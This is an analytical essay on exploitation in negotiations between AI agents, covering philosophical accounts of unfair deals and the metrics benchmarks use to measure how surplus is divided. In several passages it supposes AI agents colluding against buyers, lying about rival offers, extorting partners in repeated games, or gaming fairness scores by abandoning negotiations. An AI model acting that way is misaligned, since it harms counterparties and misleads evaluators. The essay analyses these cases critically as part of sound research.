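Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice that lets one party gain more and makes the other gain less than they otherwise would. The traveller with the stolen belongings fits this account well. A worker who earns $2 an hour because someone has unjustly deprived her of other jobs also fits, but one who earns $2 because her skills are in low demand does not. Steiner explains in *Exploitation Takes Time* that exploitation differs from robbery because its victims don't own what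 the exploiter gains.

Matt Zwolinski argues that a rescuer who demands everything a stranded hiker owns exploits him, even if the hiker is stranded because he planned poorly. Benjamin Ferguson disagrees because if people must limit what they demand from anyone in trouble, some will take more risks and leave others to bear part of the consequences. One compromise is to let the rescuer charge a careless hiker more than a blameless one, up to a limit.

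### How the parties reached agreement

A deal can also be unfair because of how one side obtained the other's consent. Deception is the clearest case. A seller who invents a rival offer of $90 gives the buyer a false reason to pay $94. If she instead keeps quiet about her $40 cost, she takes advantage of his ignorance without adding to it, and many people consider this a normal part of bargaining.

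Whether a threat is wrong depends largely on what the person making it already owes. A seller who threatens to keep her own property is usually within her rights. But if she agrees to sell it for $70 and then threatens not to deliver unless the buyer pays $94, she is demanding extra money for something she already owes him.

Ferguson argues that an exploiter must gain unfairly and also either believe that the gain wrongs the other party or be negligent in failing to believe it. He reasons that unfair deals are so common that people often can't tell which side has gained too much, and that it would be odd to blame either of them.

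This condition is hard to apply to AI agents because the agent may recognise that a price is far too high while its principal knows only that the item sold. If principals could avoid blame by not looking, the same prices would no longer count as exploitation once an agent did the selling. The condition also covers negligence, which partly prevents this, since someone who tells an agent to find desperate buyers ought to know what it will do.

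### If refusing is permissible, how can a deal be wrong?

The seller is normally free to keep her item. Selling it for $94 leaves both her and the buyer better off, so it is hard to see how the sale could be worse than no sale. Philosophers call this argument the nonworseness claim. In Guzmán and Munger's (2019) version, from *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, it can't be immoral for two negotiators to benefit each other by trading if each has a right not to trade.

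The claim applies only if both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. It therefore doesn't cover AI sellers that collude at buyers' expense, or an agent that talks another into selling below cost. It also doesn't cover a deal that an agent wins by lying, because the other side hasn't properly consented.

Even when a deal meets the conditions, most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the claim. A common reply is that the seller could also sell at a fair price. She may have no duty to sell, but if she does, she has to offer reasonable terms. Richard calls the idea that an employer can exploit workers without owing them a job "the reasonable view". It has the uncomfortable implication that a seller who charges $94 acts wrongly and one who refuses to sell does not, even though the buyer would rather deal with the first.

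If selling water to disaster victims at inflated prices is no worse than staying at home, one could also conclude that staying at home is worse than people usually think. This is plausible when someone's life is at risk, but much less so for a $40 item that the buyer doesn't need.

Another possibility is that such a deal is wrong but nobody should prohibit it. Suppose a regulator bans prices above $70. A seller with a cost of $40 and no other customer will still sell, and the buyer saves $24. If her cost is $75, the ban stops the sale, and the buyer loses whatever he would have gained. Wood warned that banning exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people worse off, and suggested giving them resources so they can refuse.

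Guzmán and Munger weigh nonworseness against "euvoluntariness", or whether an exchange is truly voluntary. For example, a person who will die without water can consent to a price and still have no real choice.

### Five routes to a lopsided price

The accounts give different verdicts on the mechanisms that can lead two AI agents to a 90–10 split:

| Source of the seller's advantage | Fair market price | Vulnerability or domination | How they reached agreement |
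|---|---|---|---|
| She has another buyer | Fair | Fair, unless this buyer is desperate | Fair, if the other offer is real |
| She extorts in repeated play | Unfair, if the partner could get better terms elsewhere | Exploitative | Exploitative, if defecting breaks an agreement |
| She knows the buyer's limit | Unfair, if he pays more than others do | Depends on his need | Depends on how she learned it |
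| She has a stronger model | Unfair, if the price is above the market's | Depends on whether he could get an equal agent | Fair, if her agent is honest |
| His agent concedes too readily | Unfair, if the price is above the market's | Exploitative, if she knowingly presses the weakness | Fair, if her agent is honest |

The accounts come closest to agreeing on cases where the seller has another buyer and cases of extortion. A real rival offer shows that someone else is willing to pay a high price, so the seller isn't relying on this buyer's weakness. An extortioner relies on the harm it can do by defecting. It can still appeal to nonworseness, because its partner earns more than under mutual defection, but this defense works only if the extortioner has a right to defect.

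If each round is a sale that both sides have agreed to honour, an extortioner with an extortion factor of 7 breaks its word in 40% of rounds against a partner that always cooperates. That is wrong however the two divide the surplus. If cooperating means doing an optional favour, the extortioner has broken no promise, and the objection has to be about domination or the unequal terms. There may be no victim in a benchmark where the points belong to nobody.

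It is harder to judge whether a seller exploits a buyer by using knowledge of the most he will pay. Locke would object to charging one customer more than the going rate because of his personal need. But suppose the going rate is $90 and a buyer values the item at only $60. A seller who knows this can offer it to him for $59. The buyer then gets only $1 of the $20 surplus, but he pays $31 less than the going rate for something he would otherwise have gone without.

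A stronger model can take more of the surplus without lying or threatening. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* emphasises that people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't know they were losing out. The people with stronger agents didn't know they were winning either, so on Ferguson's account they probably hadn't exploited anyone, even if some prices were unfair. That excuse is weaker once users know that a better model gets better prices and choose one for that reason.

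When a buyer's agent concedes too much, the seller may have only accepted a generous offer. The buyer's complaint is then mainly against his own agent or the company that supplied it. The case is different if the seller discovers that the buyer's agent agrees to anything and raises her price accordingly. Her conduct would be wrong on Goodin's account if the buyer is vulnerable, but it might not be on a purely procedural account, since she has neither deceived nor threatened anyone.

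### Loyalty and hard bargaining

An agent that settles for $70 when it could have got $94 gives away $24 of its principal's money. The principal may have a good reason to bargain hard, such as debts to pay or losses on other sales. Locke defended high corn prices partly because merchants need profits in good markets to cover losses in bad ones. Hard bargaining is also generally lawful and expected. When each side has a capable, loyal agent to defend its interests, neither agent needs to decide what would be fair.

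However, loyalty doesn't permit an agent to do what its principal may not do, such as lie about a rival offer. The defence also assumes that the two agents are about equally capable. When one company supplies both agents, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, it has some responsibility to the principals on both sides.

Another defence of unequal shares is that the parties contributed unequally. In 1933, the economist Joan Robinson defined exploitation as paying less for labour or another input than its marginal product, the amount it adds to output. This test doesn't settle how two people should divide the surplus from a sale. The whole $60 disappears if either the buyer or the seller withdraws, so each could claim all of it.

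A rival buyer makes the test more useful. If a second buyer would pay $80, the first adds only $20 to the surplus, and by this standard has no claim to a price below $80. Contribution can also justify rewarding skill that creates value for both sides, such as finding an easy way to accommodate a job candidate's preferred start date. It doesn't justify rewarding an agent for talking a price up from $70 to $94, since that adds nothing to the surplus.

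In October 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about agents that haggle, settle customer-service disputes or negotiate pay. According to the newspaper's two unnamed sources, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side.

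One idea was for users to sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

A signed mandate would let a principal decide for herself whether to give up money for the sake of fairness, but it wouldn't settle what her agent owes the other side, who hasn't signed anything. The professional rules that Anthropic's researchers cite in their report on Project Swap don't settle that either. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their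 client, but these measures, too, mainly protect the principal.

Fairness may reduce the principal's gains only slightly. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents in Project Swap scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. That is a sixth of the gain from switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus. But a book swap can easily please both sides, whereas in a sale the principal loses every dollar its agent concedes.

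Large differences between models also make it matter who can afford the best one. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the 180,000-negotiation study, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could help people who have never been able to pay for a representative. She added that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to the people with the most resources. The same price could then become harder to defend under accounts of exploitation that stress power or past injustice.

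A 90% share is evidence of exploitation because deception, threats and pressure on desperate people often produce such shares. But genuine competition and harmless differences in skill can produce them too, so the share alone can't establish exploitation. It is stronger evidence when researchers rule out the innocent explanations, for example by giving both sides the same information and equally good alternatives. To judge the $94 sale, we would also need to know what the item sells for elsewhere, how badly the buyer needed it, and what the seller's agent did to get him to agree.

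## Measures of how surplus is divided

A lopsided split doesn't prove exploitation, but researchers need to detect one before they can investigate it. They can measure how the parties divide a gain in several ways. For the $40 item, $70 is an even price and $94 is a very uneven one by all of these measures. But the measures require different information, and each can make a lopsided result look balanced.

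### Shares, ratios and the smaller gain

The most direct measure is the surplus share, one party's gain divided by the total surplus. If the seller's share is *s*, the buyer's is 1 − *s*, and both lie between 0 and 1 as long as neither side loses. Unlike most other measures, the share shows which side did better. Calculating it requires both parties' reservation prices, which researchers can assign in a simulation but rarely know in a real sale.

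Zhang and colleagues' results show that agents with nearly the same agreement rate can take very different shares of the surplus. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the deals worth closing and took 52% of the surplus in them. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and took 70%. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer also closed 99.9% but took only 39%.

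The ratio of gains is the larger gain divided by the smaller, so it is 1 at $70 and 9 at $94. It has no upper limit, so a few extreme deals can dominate an average. If nine sales split evenly and a tenth splits 99–1, the average ratio is 10.8. The ratio is undefined when nobody gains. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero.

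The minimum gain is the amount the worse-off party gets, which is $30 when the sale price is $70 and $6 when it is $94. It is useful when the main concern is whether the weaker side got anything worthwhile. It doesn't show how much the other side took, because a minimum of $6 could come from the $94 sale or from an even split of a $12 surplus.

The minimum gain still makes sense when one side loses. If the item sells for $110, the minimum is −$10. The seller's share is then 117% and the buyer's is −17%, which are hard to interpret. If both sides lose $10, each has half of the total loss, so a formula based on shares gives a perfect score.

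### The Gini coefficient, Jain's index and the Nash score

The Gini coefficient compares every party's gain with every other party's:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*ḡ*)

Here *n* is the number of parties, *g*ᵢ is one party's gain and *ḡ* is the average gain. Perfect equality gives 0. With two parties the formula reduces to |2*s* − 1| / 2, which is 0.4 at $94, close to the two-party maximum of 0.5.

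*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) measures equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure GovSim later used. The $94 sale scores 0.6, and a sale in which one side takes everything scores 0.5, the lowest possible score for two parties. A reader who assumes the scale starts at 0 would mistake both for middling results.

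Perolat and colleagues report efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace separately for agents that collect apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain. In one experiment, only one of 12 agents had a beam that could remove others from the game for 25 steps. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the rest. Inequality rose on maps where agents could keep each other out of territory.

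Jain's index comes from research on sharing computer networks. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, define it as

*J* = (Σ *g*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ *g*ᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when everyone gets the same amount and 1/*n* when one of *n* parties gets everything. If ten people out of a hundred get $2 each and the others get nothing, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who benefited. For two parties, it is 0.5 / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²), where *s* is one party's share of the surplus, or about 0.61 at $94.

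The normalised Nash score, which Erdogan and colleagues use, is 4*s*(1 − *s*) for a two-party split.

| Split | Price | Ratio of gains | Minimum gain | Gini | Jain's index | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | $70.00 | 1 | $30.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60–40 | $76.00 | 1.5 | $24.00 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 70–30 | $82.00 | 2.3 | $18.00 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 80–20 | $88.00 | 4 | $12.00 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
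| 90–10 | $94.00 | 9 | $6.00 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 99–1 | $99.40 | 99 | $0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

For two parties, the last three columns contain the same information. If *d* is the difference between the two shares, the Gini coefficient is *d*/2, Jain's index is 1/(1 + *d*²) and the Nash score is 1 − *d*². All three therefore rank splits in the same order, and none shows which side got more. The Nash score distinguishes most clearly between very unequal splits, falling from 0.36 at 90–10 to 0.04 at 99–1.

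When a deal covers several issues, the parties can also waste part of the surplus. A researcher can reflect both waste and inequality in one score by expressing each party's gain as a fraction of the largest possible surplus and multiplying the two fractions. An even split of 80% of the possible surplus then scores 0.16, the same as an 80–20 split of all of it.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) measures efficiency separately from balance. It counts how many of a model's contracts come close to the largest possible total surplus, then how many of those are also balanced, meaning split about 72–28 or more evenly. Claude reached efficient contracts 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. But their rates of contracts that were both efficient and balanced were almost the same, 8.5% and 8.1%, because Claude's efficient contracts were often unbalanced.

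### Turning a score back into a split

The larger share in a split is (1 + √(1 − s)) / 2, where s is the Nash score. In the four-message bargaining games, GPT-5.1's average score was 0.84 with coarse information, which corresponds to a 70–30 split, and 0.24 with full information, which corresponds to about 94–6.

However, converting an average score back into a split exaggerates the typical imbalance unless every deal was equally uneven. Suppose half of all sales split the surplus 50–50 and half split it 90–10. The larger share averages 70%, and a 70–30 split scores 0.84. But the average of the scores is 0.68, which converts to a 78–22 split.

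An average score limits what the average split could have been. If nobody lost money, an average score of 0.24 means that the larger share averaged between 88% and 94%. The lower figure applies if some deals split evenly and one side took everything in the rest. For an average score of 0.84, the range is 58% to 70%. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5.1's deals were more uneven on average with full information, however the individual scores varied.

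### Distance from a bargaining solution

Another measure is the distance between the actual deal and a chosen reference deal. With the Nash solution as the reference, the $94 sale is $24 away, or 40% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues keep the sign of the difference, so a positive number means the seller did better than an even split. They describe the midpoint as a reference point, not a prediction of how rational agents would bargain under their rules.

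How fair a deal appears depends on which solution it is compared with. For the earlier buyer with only $76 to spend, a price of $70 is fair by the Nash solution but $7.50 too high by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A researcher also has to know every deal the parties could have made, because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each side could have gained.

Dividing the distance by the wrong number can hide a lopsided deal. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, a benchmark of economic games played in natural language, score the fairness of a price *p* as

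1 − 4 × ((*p* − midpoint) / *M*)²

*M* sets the general level of prices, and each side values the item at 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times *M*. Suppose *M* is $100, the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $100. At a price of $100 the seller takes the entire surplus, yet the fairness score is 0.96, because the price is $10 from the midpoint of the two values and the score divides that distance by *M*. Dividing it by the $20 surplus instead would give a score of 0.

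The largest possible surplus in these games is 70% of *M*. A deal that gives all of that surplus to one side still scores 0.51 for fairness, so no mutually beneficial sale can score lower. This probably helps explain why changing the rules of the price negotiations moved average fairness by only about 2.5 percentage points, while efficiency moved by about 19.

### Estimating an extortion factor

The ratio of gains describes the result of a repeated game, while the extortion factor χ describes the strategy that produced it. A researcher who can't see the strategy has to estimate χ from the moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) propose a two-step method for this in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

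They first count how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They then find the extortion strategy that best fits those frequencies by choosing the constant φ and the factor χ that minimise the sum of squared errors across the four outcomes.

In their example, an extortionate strategy with a true χ of 2 plays 20 rounds against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategy should cooperate 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 of the time after the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It actually cooperated in 2 of 2, 1 of 5, 3 of 8 and 0 of 4 cases. The best-fitting χ is about 1.94, with a squared error of 0.04.

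The squared error matters as much as χ. In a tournament of 204 strategies, the alternating player had a median χ of 3.86, higher than the real extortioner with a χ of 2. But the alternating player ignores its opponent's moves, so it isn't practicing extortion. Its average squared error was 1.33, compared with 0.02 for the extortioner.

The method works least well when extortion succeeds completely. If the victim always cooperates, the record contains no evidence of how the extortioner would respond to a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate. Their tournament matches lasted 2,000 rounds, but many experiments with language models last about 30, which leaves few observations of each outcome.

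A χ averaged over opponents can also be misleading. The highest-scoring strategies in the tournament extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones.

### Choosing a baseline

Every measure of division depends on where the researcher starts counting. When the extortioner with a χ of 7 plays someone who always cooperates, the two average 2.4 and 1.2 points per round. Each would get 1 from mutual defection:

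| | Raw payoffs | Gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.4 and 0.2 |
| Larger share | 67% | 87.5% |
| Ratio | 2 | 7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.375 |
| Jain's index | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Nash score | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The players are 1.2 points apart in both columns. Raw payoffs make this gap look small because they include a point each player would have had anyway. Jain, Chiu and Hawe prove that giving everyone the same extra amount raises their index unless the amounts were already equal. If a game paid both players 10 extra points per round, the Gini coefficient on raw payoffs would fall to 0.025, although the extortion would be just as severe.

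Perolat and colleagues and GovSim both calculate equality from the agents' raw rewards. In the earlier fishery example, the four agents that catch 1 ton a month get 12 tons each over 12 months. If all five had emptied a full lake in the first month and shared the fish equally, each would have had 20 tons. Compared with that baseline, each of the four loses 8 tons by preserving the fish stock, and this loss can't be calculated from the catches alone.

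An outside option also changes the baseline. If another buyer has offered the seller $80, her share of the surplus at a price of $94 falls from 90% to 70%, and the Nash score rises from 0.36 to 0.84. This makes the sale look much fairer, which is misleading if the $80 offer isn't real.

Delay can also change what each player gains. In GLEE's bargaining game, two players divide a sum of money, and each player's share loses value at its own rate. Shapira and colleagues calculate fairness from the agreed percentages, before subtracting those losses. Suppose Alice's money loses 20% of its value each round and Bob's loses nothing. An equal split agreed in the third round counts as perfectly fair, but Alice gets only 39% of the value that remains.

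### Failed negotiations

A failed negotiation leaves nothing to divide, and researchers score it differently. Erdogan and colleagues give it 0, while Shapira and colleagues give it 1 because both sides end up with the same payoff. Shapira and colleagues' fairness formula for GLEE's bargaining game is otherwise identical to the Nash score. If half of all negotiations fail and the rest end in 90–10 splits, the average score is 0.18 under the first rule and 0.68 under the second.

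Scoring failed negotiations as 0 combines how often agents agree and how evenly they split the surplus into one number. An average of 0.64 could mean that every negotiation ended in an 80–20 split, or that 64% ended in even splits and the rest failed. Scoring failures as 1 is worse for detecting exploitation, because an agent that makes lopsided deals can raise its average by walking away from other negotiations.

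*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running an online business, warns of a different problem if failures are left out, because an agent could then score well by taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest. Its agents that captured the most surplus per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until talks collapsed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 took 72% of the surplus when it reached a deal, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. But it closed only 95.1% of the deals worth closing, so with failures included its share was 68.6%, marginally behind Claude Opus 4.6's 69.4%.

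### Averages that hide opposite imbalances

In 30 negotiations with full information and six messages, Grok 4.7's sellers averaged 58% of the surplus. They averaged 98.7% when they opened the bargaining and 17.4% when the buyer did. A 58–42 split would have a Nash score of 0.97. Scoring the seller-first and buyer-first averages separately gives 0.05 and 0.57, for a mean of 0.31. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal and then averaged the scores, which gave 0.17.

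Scoring each deal before averaging keeps opposite imbalances from cancelling out, but it also discards their direction. The average score is 0.36 whether sellers take 90% of the surplus every time or buyers and sellers take turns getting 90%. The score therefore can't show whether buyers lose out systematically or the gains even out over time. Telling these cases apart requires each role's share as well as the score.

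### Small surpluses

When the surplus is small, a small change in price can greatly change each side's share. In the failed negotiation between a seller with a cost of 22.4 and a buyer with a value of 26.6, the seller would have taken 62% of the surplus at a price of 25 and 86% at 26. In the $60 sale, a $1 change in price shifts less than 2% of the surplus. Agents that bargain in whole dollars may be unable to split the surplus equally.

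Averaging shares gives these tiny deals the same weight as large ones. Suppose a seller takes 90% of a $60 surplus in one sale and 10% of a $2 surplus in another. Her average share is 50%, but she has taken $54.20 of the $62, or 87%. Dividing total gains by total surplus avoids this, although a few large deals can then determine the result. Erdogan and colleagues weight their auctions by the gains available but count every bargaining game equally.

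The Gini coefficient has the same weakness because its formula divides by the average. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the coefficient beside the cooperation level and the average resources, and adds a small constant to the average so that the calculation still works when the average is near zero. When the group has almost nothing, the constant also pulls the coefficient towards 0, so the group can look more equal than it is.

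### Comparing one party's gain with another's

Surplus shares, the Gini coefficient, Jain's index and the minimum gain all count a unit of gain the same whoever receives it. This is reasonable when gains are profits in dollars, but not when they are satisfaction, as in Bill and Jack's swap, because satisfaction has no common scale.

Suppose the buyer's agent reports two points for every dollar he saves and the seller's agent reports one point for every dollar she earns. At $70, each still gains $30, but their gains in points are 60 and 30, so the seller appears to get only a third of the total. Equal gains in points would require a price of $80, even though only the units have changed.

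Two measures can stay the same under this kind of rescaling. The product of the gains is still highest at $70, where it is 1,800. At $94 it is 54 × 12 = 648, which is 36% of the maximum, as before. A Nash score is therefore independent of units if the researcher divides by the largest available product. The shortcut 4*s*(1 − *s*) does depend on units, because it would now give the $70 sale a score of 0.89 instead of 1.

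The other is the Kalai-Smorodinsky comparison, which expresses each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could have gained. At $94 these fractions are 90% and 10% in any units. The value of the extortion factor χ does depend on the units. Doubling the victim's points changes a χ of 9 to 4.5, although the two players' gains still rise and fall in a fixed proportion.

These scores are robust because they never compare the parties' gains directly. They measure how far a deal is from a reference point, and a perfect score doesn't mean that both parties benefited equally.

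Economists have long argued about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that someone who ranks social outcomes may need comparable information about people's welfare or about what they are able to do. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using such information is the most promising way around Arrow's result that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that social choice doesn't strictly require comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but that a broader version of the requirement holds.

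How well dollars measure the division of surplus between AI agents depends on whom the agents represent. If they represent companies, the companies' profits can be compared in dollars. If they represent people, equal dollars may not mean equal benefits, because $6 matters more to someone who is short of money. A dollar measure then shows how the agents divided the money, but not how much each person's life improved.

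### More than two parties

With more than two parties, the measures can disagree about which outcome is more equal. In the fishery, compare a month in which one agent catches 46 tons and four catch 1 ton each with a month in which four agents catch 12.5 tons each and the fifth catches nothing:

| | 46, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Jain's index | 0.24 | 0.80 |
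| Minimum catch | 1 ton | 0 tons |
| Nash score for five parties | 0.0005 | 0 |

The second month scores much better on the Gini coefficient and Jain's index. The first scores better on the minimum and on the Nash score, which is a product and therefore falls to zero if anyone gets zero, however well the others do. Which answer is better depends on whether the researcher cares more about the overall spread or about leaving nobody out.

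The ratio of the smallest gain to the largest also works for groups, but it ignores everyone in between. Jain, Chiu and Hawe give the example of three users who receive $1, $3 and $5. If the middle user receives $4 instead, the ratio is still 1 to 5, while Jain's index rises from 0.77 to 0.79.

Group size also affects the range of these measures. When one party takes everything, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 for two parties and 0.8 for five. Multiplying it by *n*/(*n* − 1) makes the maximum 1 for any group size, and raises the coefficient for the $94 sale from 0.4 to 0.8. Jain's index has a minimum of 0.5 for two parties and 0.2 for five.

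Equal amounts may also be the wrong target. Jain, Chiu and Hawe suggest dividing each party's amount by what that party is entitled to before calculating the index. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, the index then equals 1 when that customer gets two thirds of the resource. The hard question is then what each party is entitled to, which theories of exploitation try to answer for a negotiated surplus.

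### What each measure requires

Even a complete set of these measures describes only outcomes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn about as much surplus as people while bargaining very differently. People tended to trade within limits set by fairness, whereas the agents made concessions to get their proposals accepted. An opponent who noticed these concessions could exploit the agents, even though their past results looked normal.

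| Measure | What a researcher needs to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus share | Every party's gain, in common units | The size of the surplus; opposite imbalances when averaged |
| Ratio of gains | Both gains, in common units | The size of the surplus; undefined if the smaller gain is zero |
| Minimum gain | Every party's gain, in common units | How much the others took |
| Gini coefficient, or 1 minus it | Every party's gain, in common units | Who gained; its range depends on group size |
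| Jain's index | Every party's gain, in common units and never negative | Who gained; its minimum depends on group size |
| Normalised Nash score | Both gains and the largest available product | Who gained; whether a low average reflects failed deals or uneven ones |
| Distance from the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | The disagreement payoffs and all the possible deals | Whether the chosen solution is fair |
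| Estimated extortion factor χ | A long record of moves, the payoffs and the fitting error | Responses to situations that never arose; one-off deals |

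## Reporting division beside cooperation

Every measure of division misses something, so a benchmark needs to report several. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues that evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who bears its burdens. He also suggests that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each way of supporting cooperation, covering its theoretical guarantees, test results and observed failures. The card could also include figures on division.

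### Five things to report

The following scheme is a proposal, not an established standard:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cooperation rate or agreement rate | Reveals mutual defection and failed talks |
| Efficiency, before and after any cost of delay | Reveals surplus that the agents failed to create or wasted |
| Distribution of surplus shares in completed interactions | Reveals how often one side takes nearly everything |
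| Worst-off party's average gain, counting failures as zero | Reveals whether anyone would do better without the interaction |
| All of these by role and by pairing of models | Reveals who gains at whose expense |

A benchmark could report the median surplus share, the split in the most lopsided tenth of deals, and the fraction of deals in which someone lost money. These figures leave out failed negotiations, so the benchmark should also report the agreement rate.

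The worst-off party's gain matters especially in groups, where total welfare can rise while contributors lose. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the group shares double what its members contribute. If 40% contribute, each contributor ends up with 0.8 points, less than the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes, while each free-rider gets 1.8. Total welfare is still 40% of the way from its minimum to its maximum, which looks like partial success.

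Reporting results by role can reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini and kept the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. But when the two models swapped roles, the split moved by about 17 percentage points. Someone who tested GPT-5-mini only as a buyer would have concluded that it bargained almost as well as the larger model.

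The division of surplus also depends on which models are paired. When different companies' best models bargained with each other, Google's took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's took only 27% as a seller, although it created nearly as much surplus as the others when it bargained with itself.

### Why one combined score is not enough

Suppose a benchmark multiplies efficiency by twice the smaller party's average share, so that an even split of the full surplus scores 1. Three very different agents could get the same score:

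| Agent | Agreement rate | Splits when it agrees | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Always 50–50 | 0.60 |
| B | 100% | Always 70–30 | 0.60 |
| C | 100% | 50–50 in 60% of deals, 100–0 in the rest | 0.60 |

Agent A needs to close more deals, B takes somewhat too much every time, and C is usually even-handed but leaves some people with nothing. A developer would have to fix a different problem in each. Users would also prefer different agents. Someone who urgently needs a sale might choose B, while someone who can easily walk away might choose A.

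Any combined score also contains a judgement about how much inequality is acceptable in exchange for more surplus. Readers can't recover the separate figures from a score of 0.60, but if a benchmark publishes them, readers can calculate a combined score that reflects their own judgement.

### Reworking a CoopEval result

The trust game in CoopEval shows how much these figures add. If the investor invests, the two players get 20 points in total. If not, they get 8. The partner's decision to share or keep the returns changes only how they divide the total. With mutual defection as the baseline, which gives each player 4 points, the four outcomes are:

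| Investor and partner | Payoffs | Cooperation rate | Efficiency | Investor's share of surplus | Worst-off player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, shares | 10 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6 |
| Invests, keeps | 0 and 20 | 50% | 100% | −33% | −4 |
| Doesn't invest, shares | 6 and 2 | 50% | 0% | No surplus | −2 |
| Doesn't invest, keeps | 4 and 4 | 0% | 0% | No surplus | 0 |

Players with a cooperation rate of 50% may have created all of the surplus or none of it. Even when efficiency is 100%, they may have split the surplus evenly, or the investor may have lost everything.

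The average payoff in this game therefore depends only on how often the investor invests. It equals 4 points plus 6 times the investment rate. Tewolde and colleagues report an average of 8.667 points with contracts, which implies that investors invested in 84 of 108 games, or 78%. Payments under a contract don't change this calculation, because they only move points from one player to the other.

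The averages for individual models reveal more about division:

| Mechanism | Efficiency | Lowest model's average payoff | Highest model's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 89% | 9.06 (GPT-4o) | 9.57 (Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning) |
| Mediation | 81% | 6.33 (GPT-4o) | 9.78 (Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning) |
| Contracts | 78% | 6.14 (Qwen) | 10.94 (Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning) |

Efficiency was fairly similar under all three mechanisms, but the gap between models was about nine times as large under contracts as under repetition.

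Gemini averaged 10.94 points, but two players can't average more than 10 each, so it must have scored more than its partners. It averaged at most 10 against copies of itself, so it must have averaged at least 11.1 against the other five models, leaving them at most 8.9. Measured from the baseline of 4 points each, Gemini took at least 59% of the surplus in those games.

Qwen's low average is harder to interpret, because other models may have taken a large share from it or it may have been in more games where nobody invested. Each model's average also pools both roles, so readers can't tell from it whether Gemini gained by keeping returns or through contract payments. A full report would give separate results for the two roles in every pairing.

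### Designing a test that can reveal lopsided splits

These figures are informative only if cooperation in the test can produce unequal outcomes. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation always produces an even split. A better test would include games with several cooperative outcomes that favour different players, such as a sale where the players can agree on any price between $40 and $100.

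Tests also need to pair agents with stronger and weaker models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or agreed on a shared budget. More capable agents increased the total surplus and also extracted more from weaker agents. Treaty bargaining was the least sensitive to gaps in capability. If each model had played only copies of itself, the researchers could have seen the increase in surplus but not the extraction.

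Each pair of models should swap roles to separate the advantage of the role from the advantage of the model. Suppose model P gets 80% of the surplus when it sells to model Q, and Q gets 60% when it sells to P. Sellers average 70%, so the seller's role gives an advantage of 20 points over an even split. P averages 60% across both roles (80% as seller and 40% as buyer), so its advantage from being the better bargainer is 10 points.

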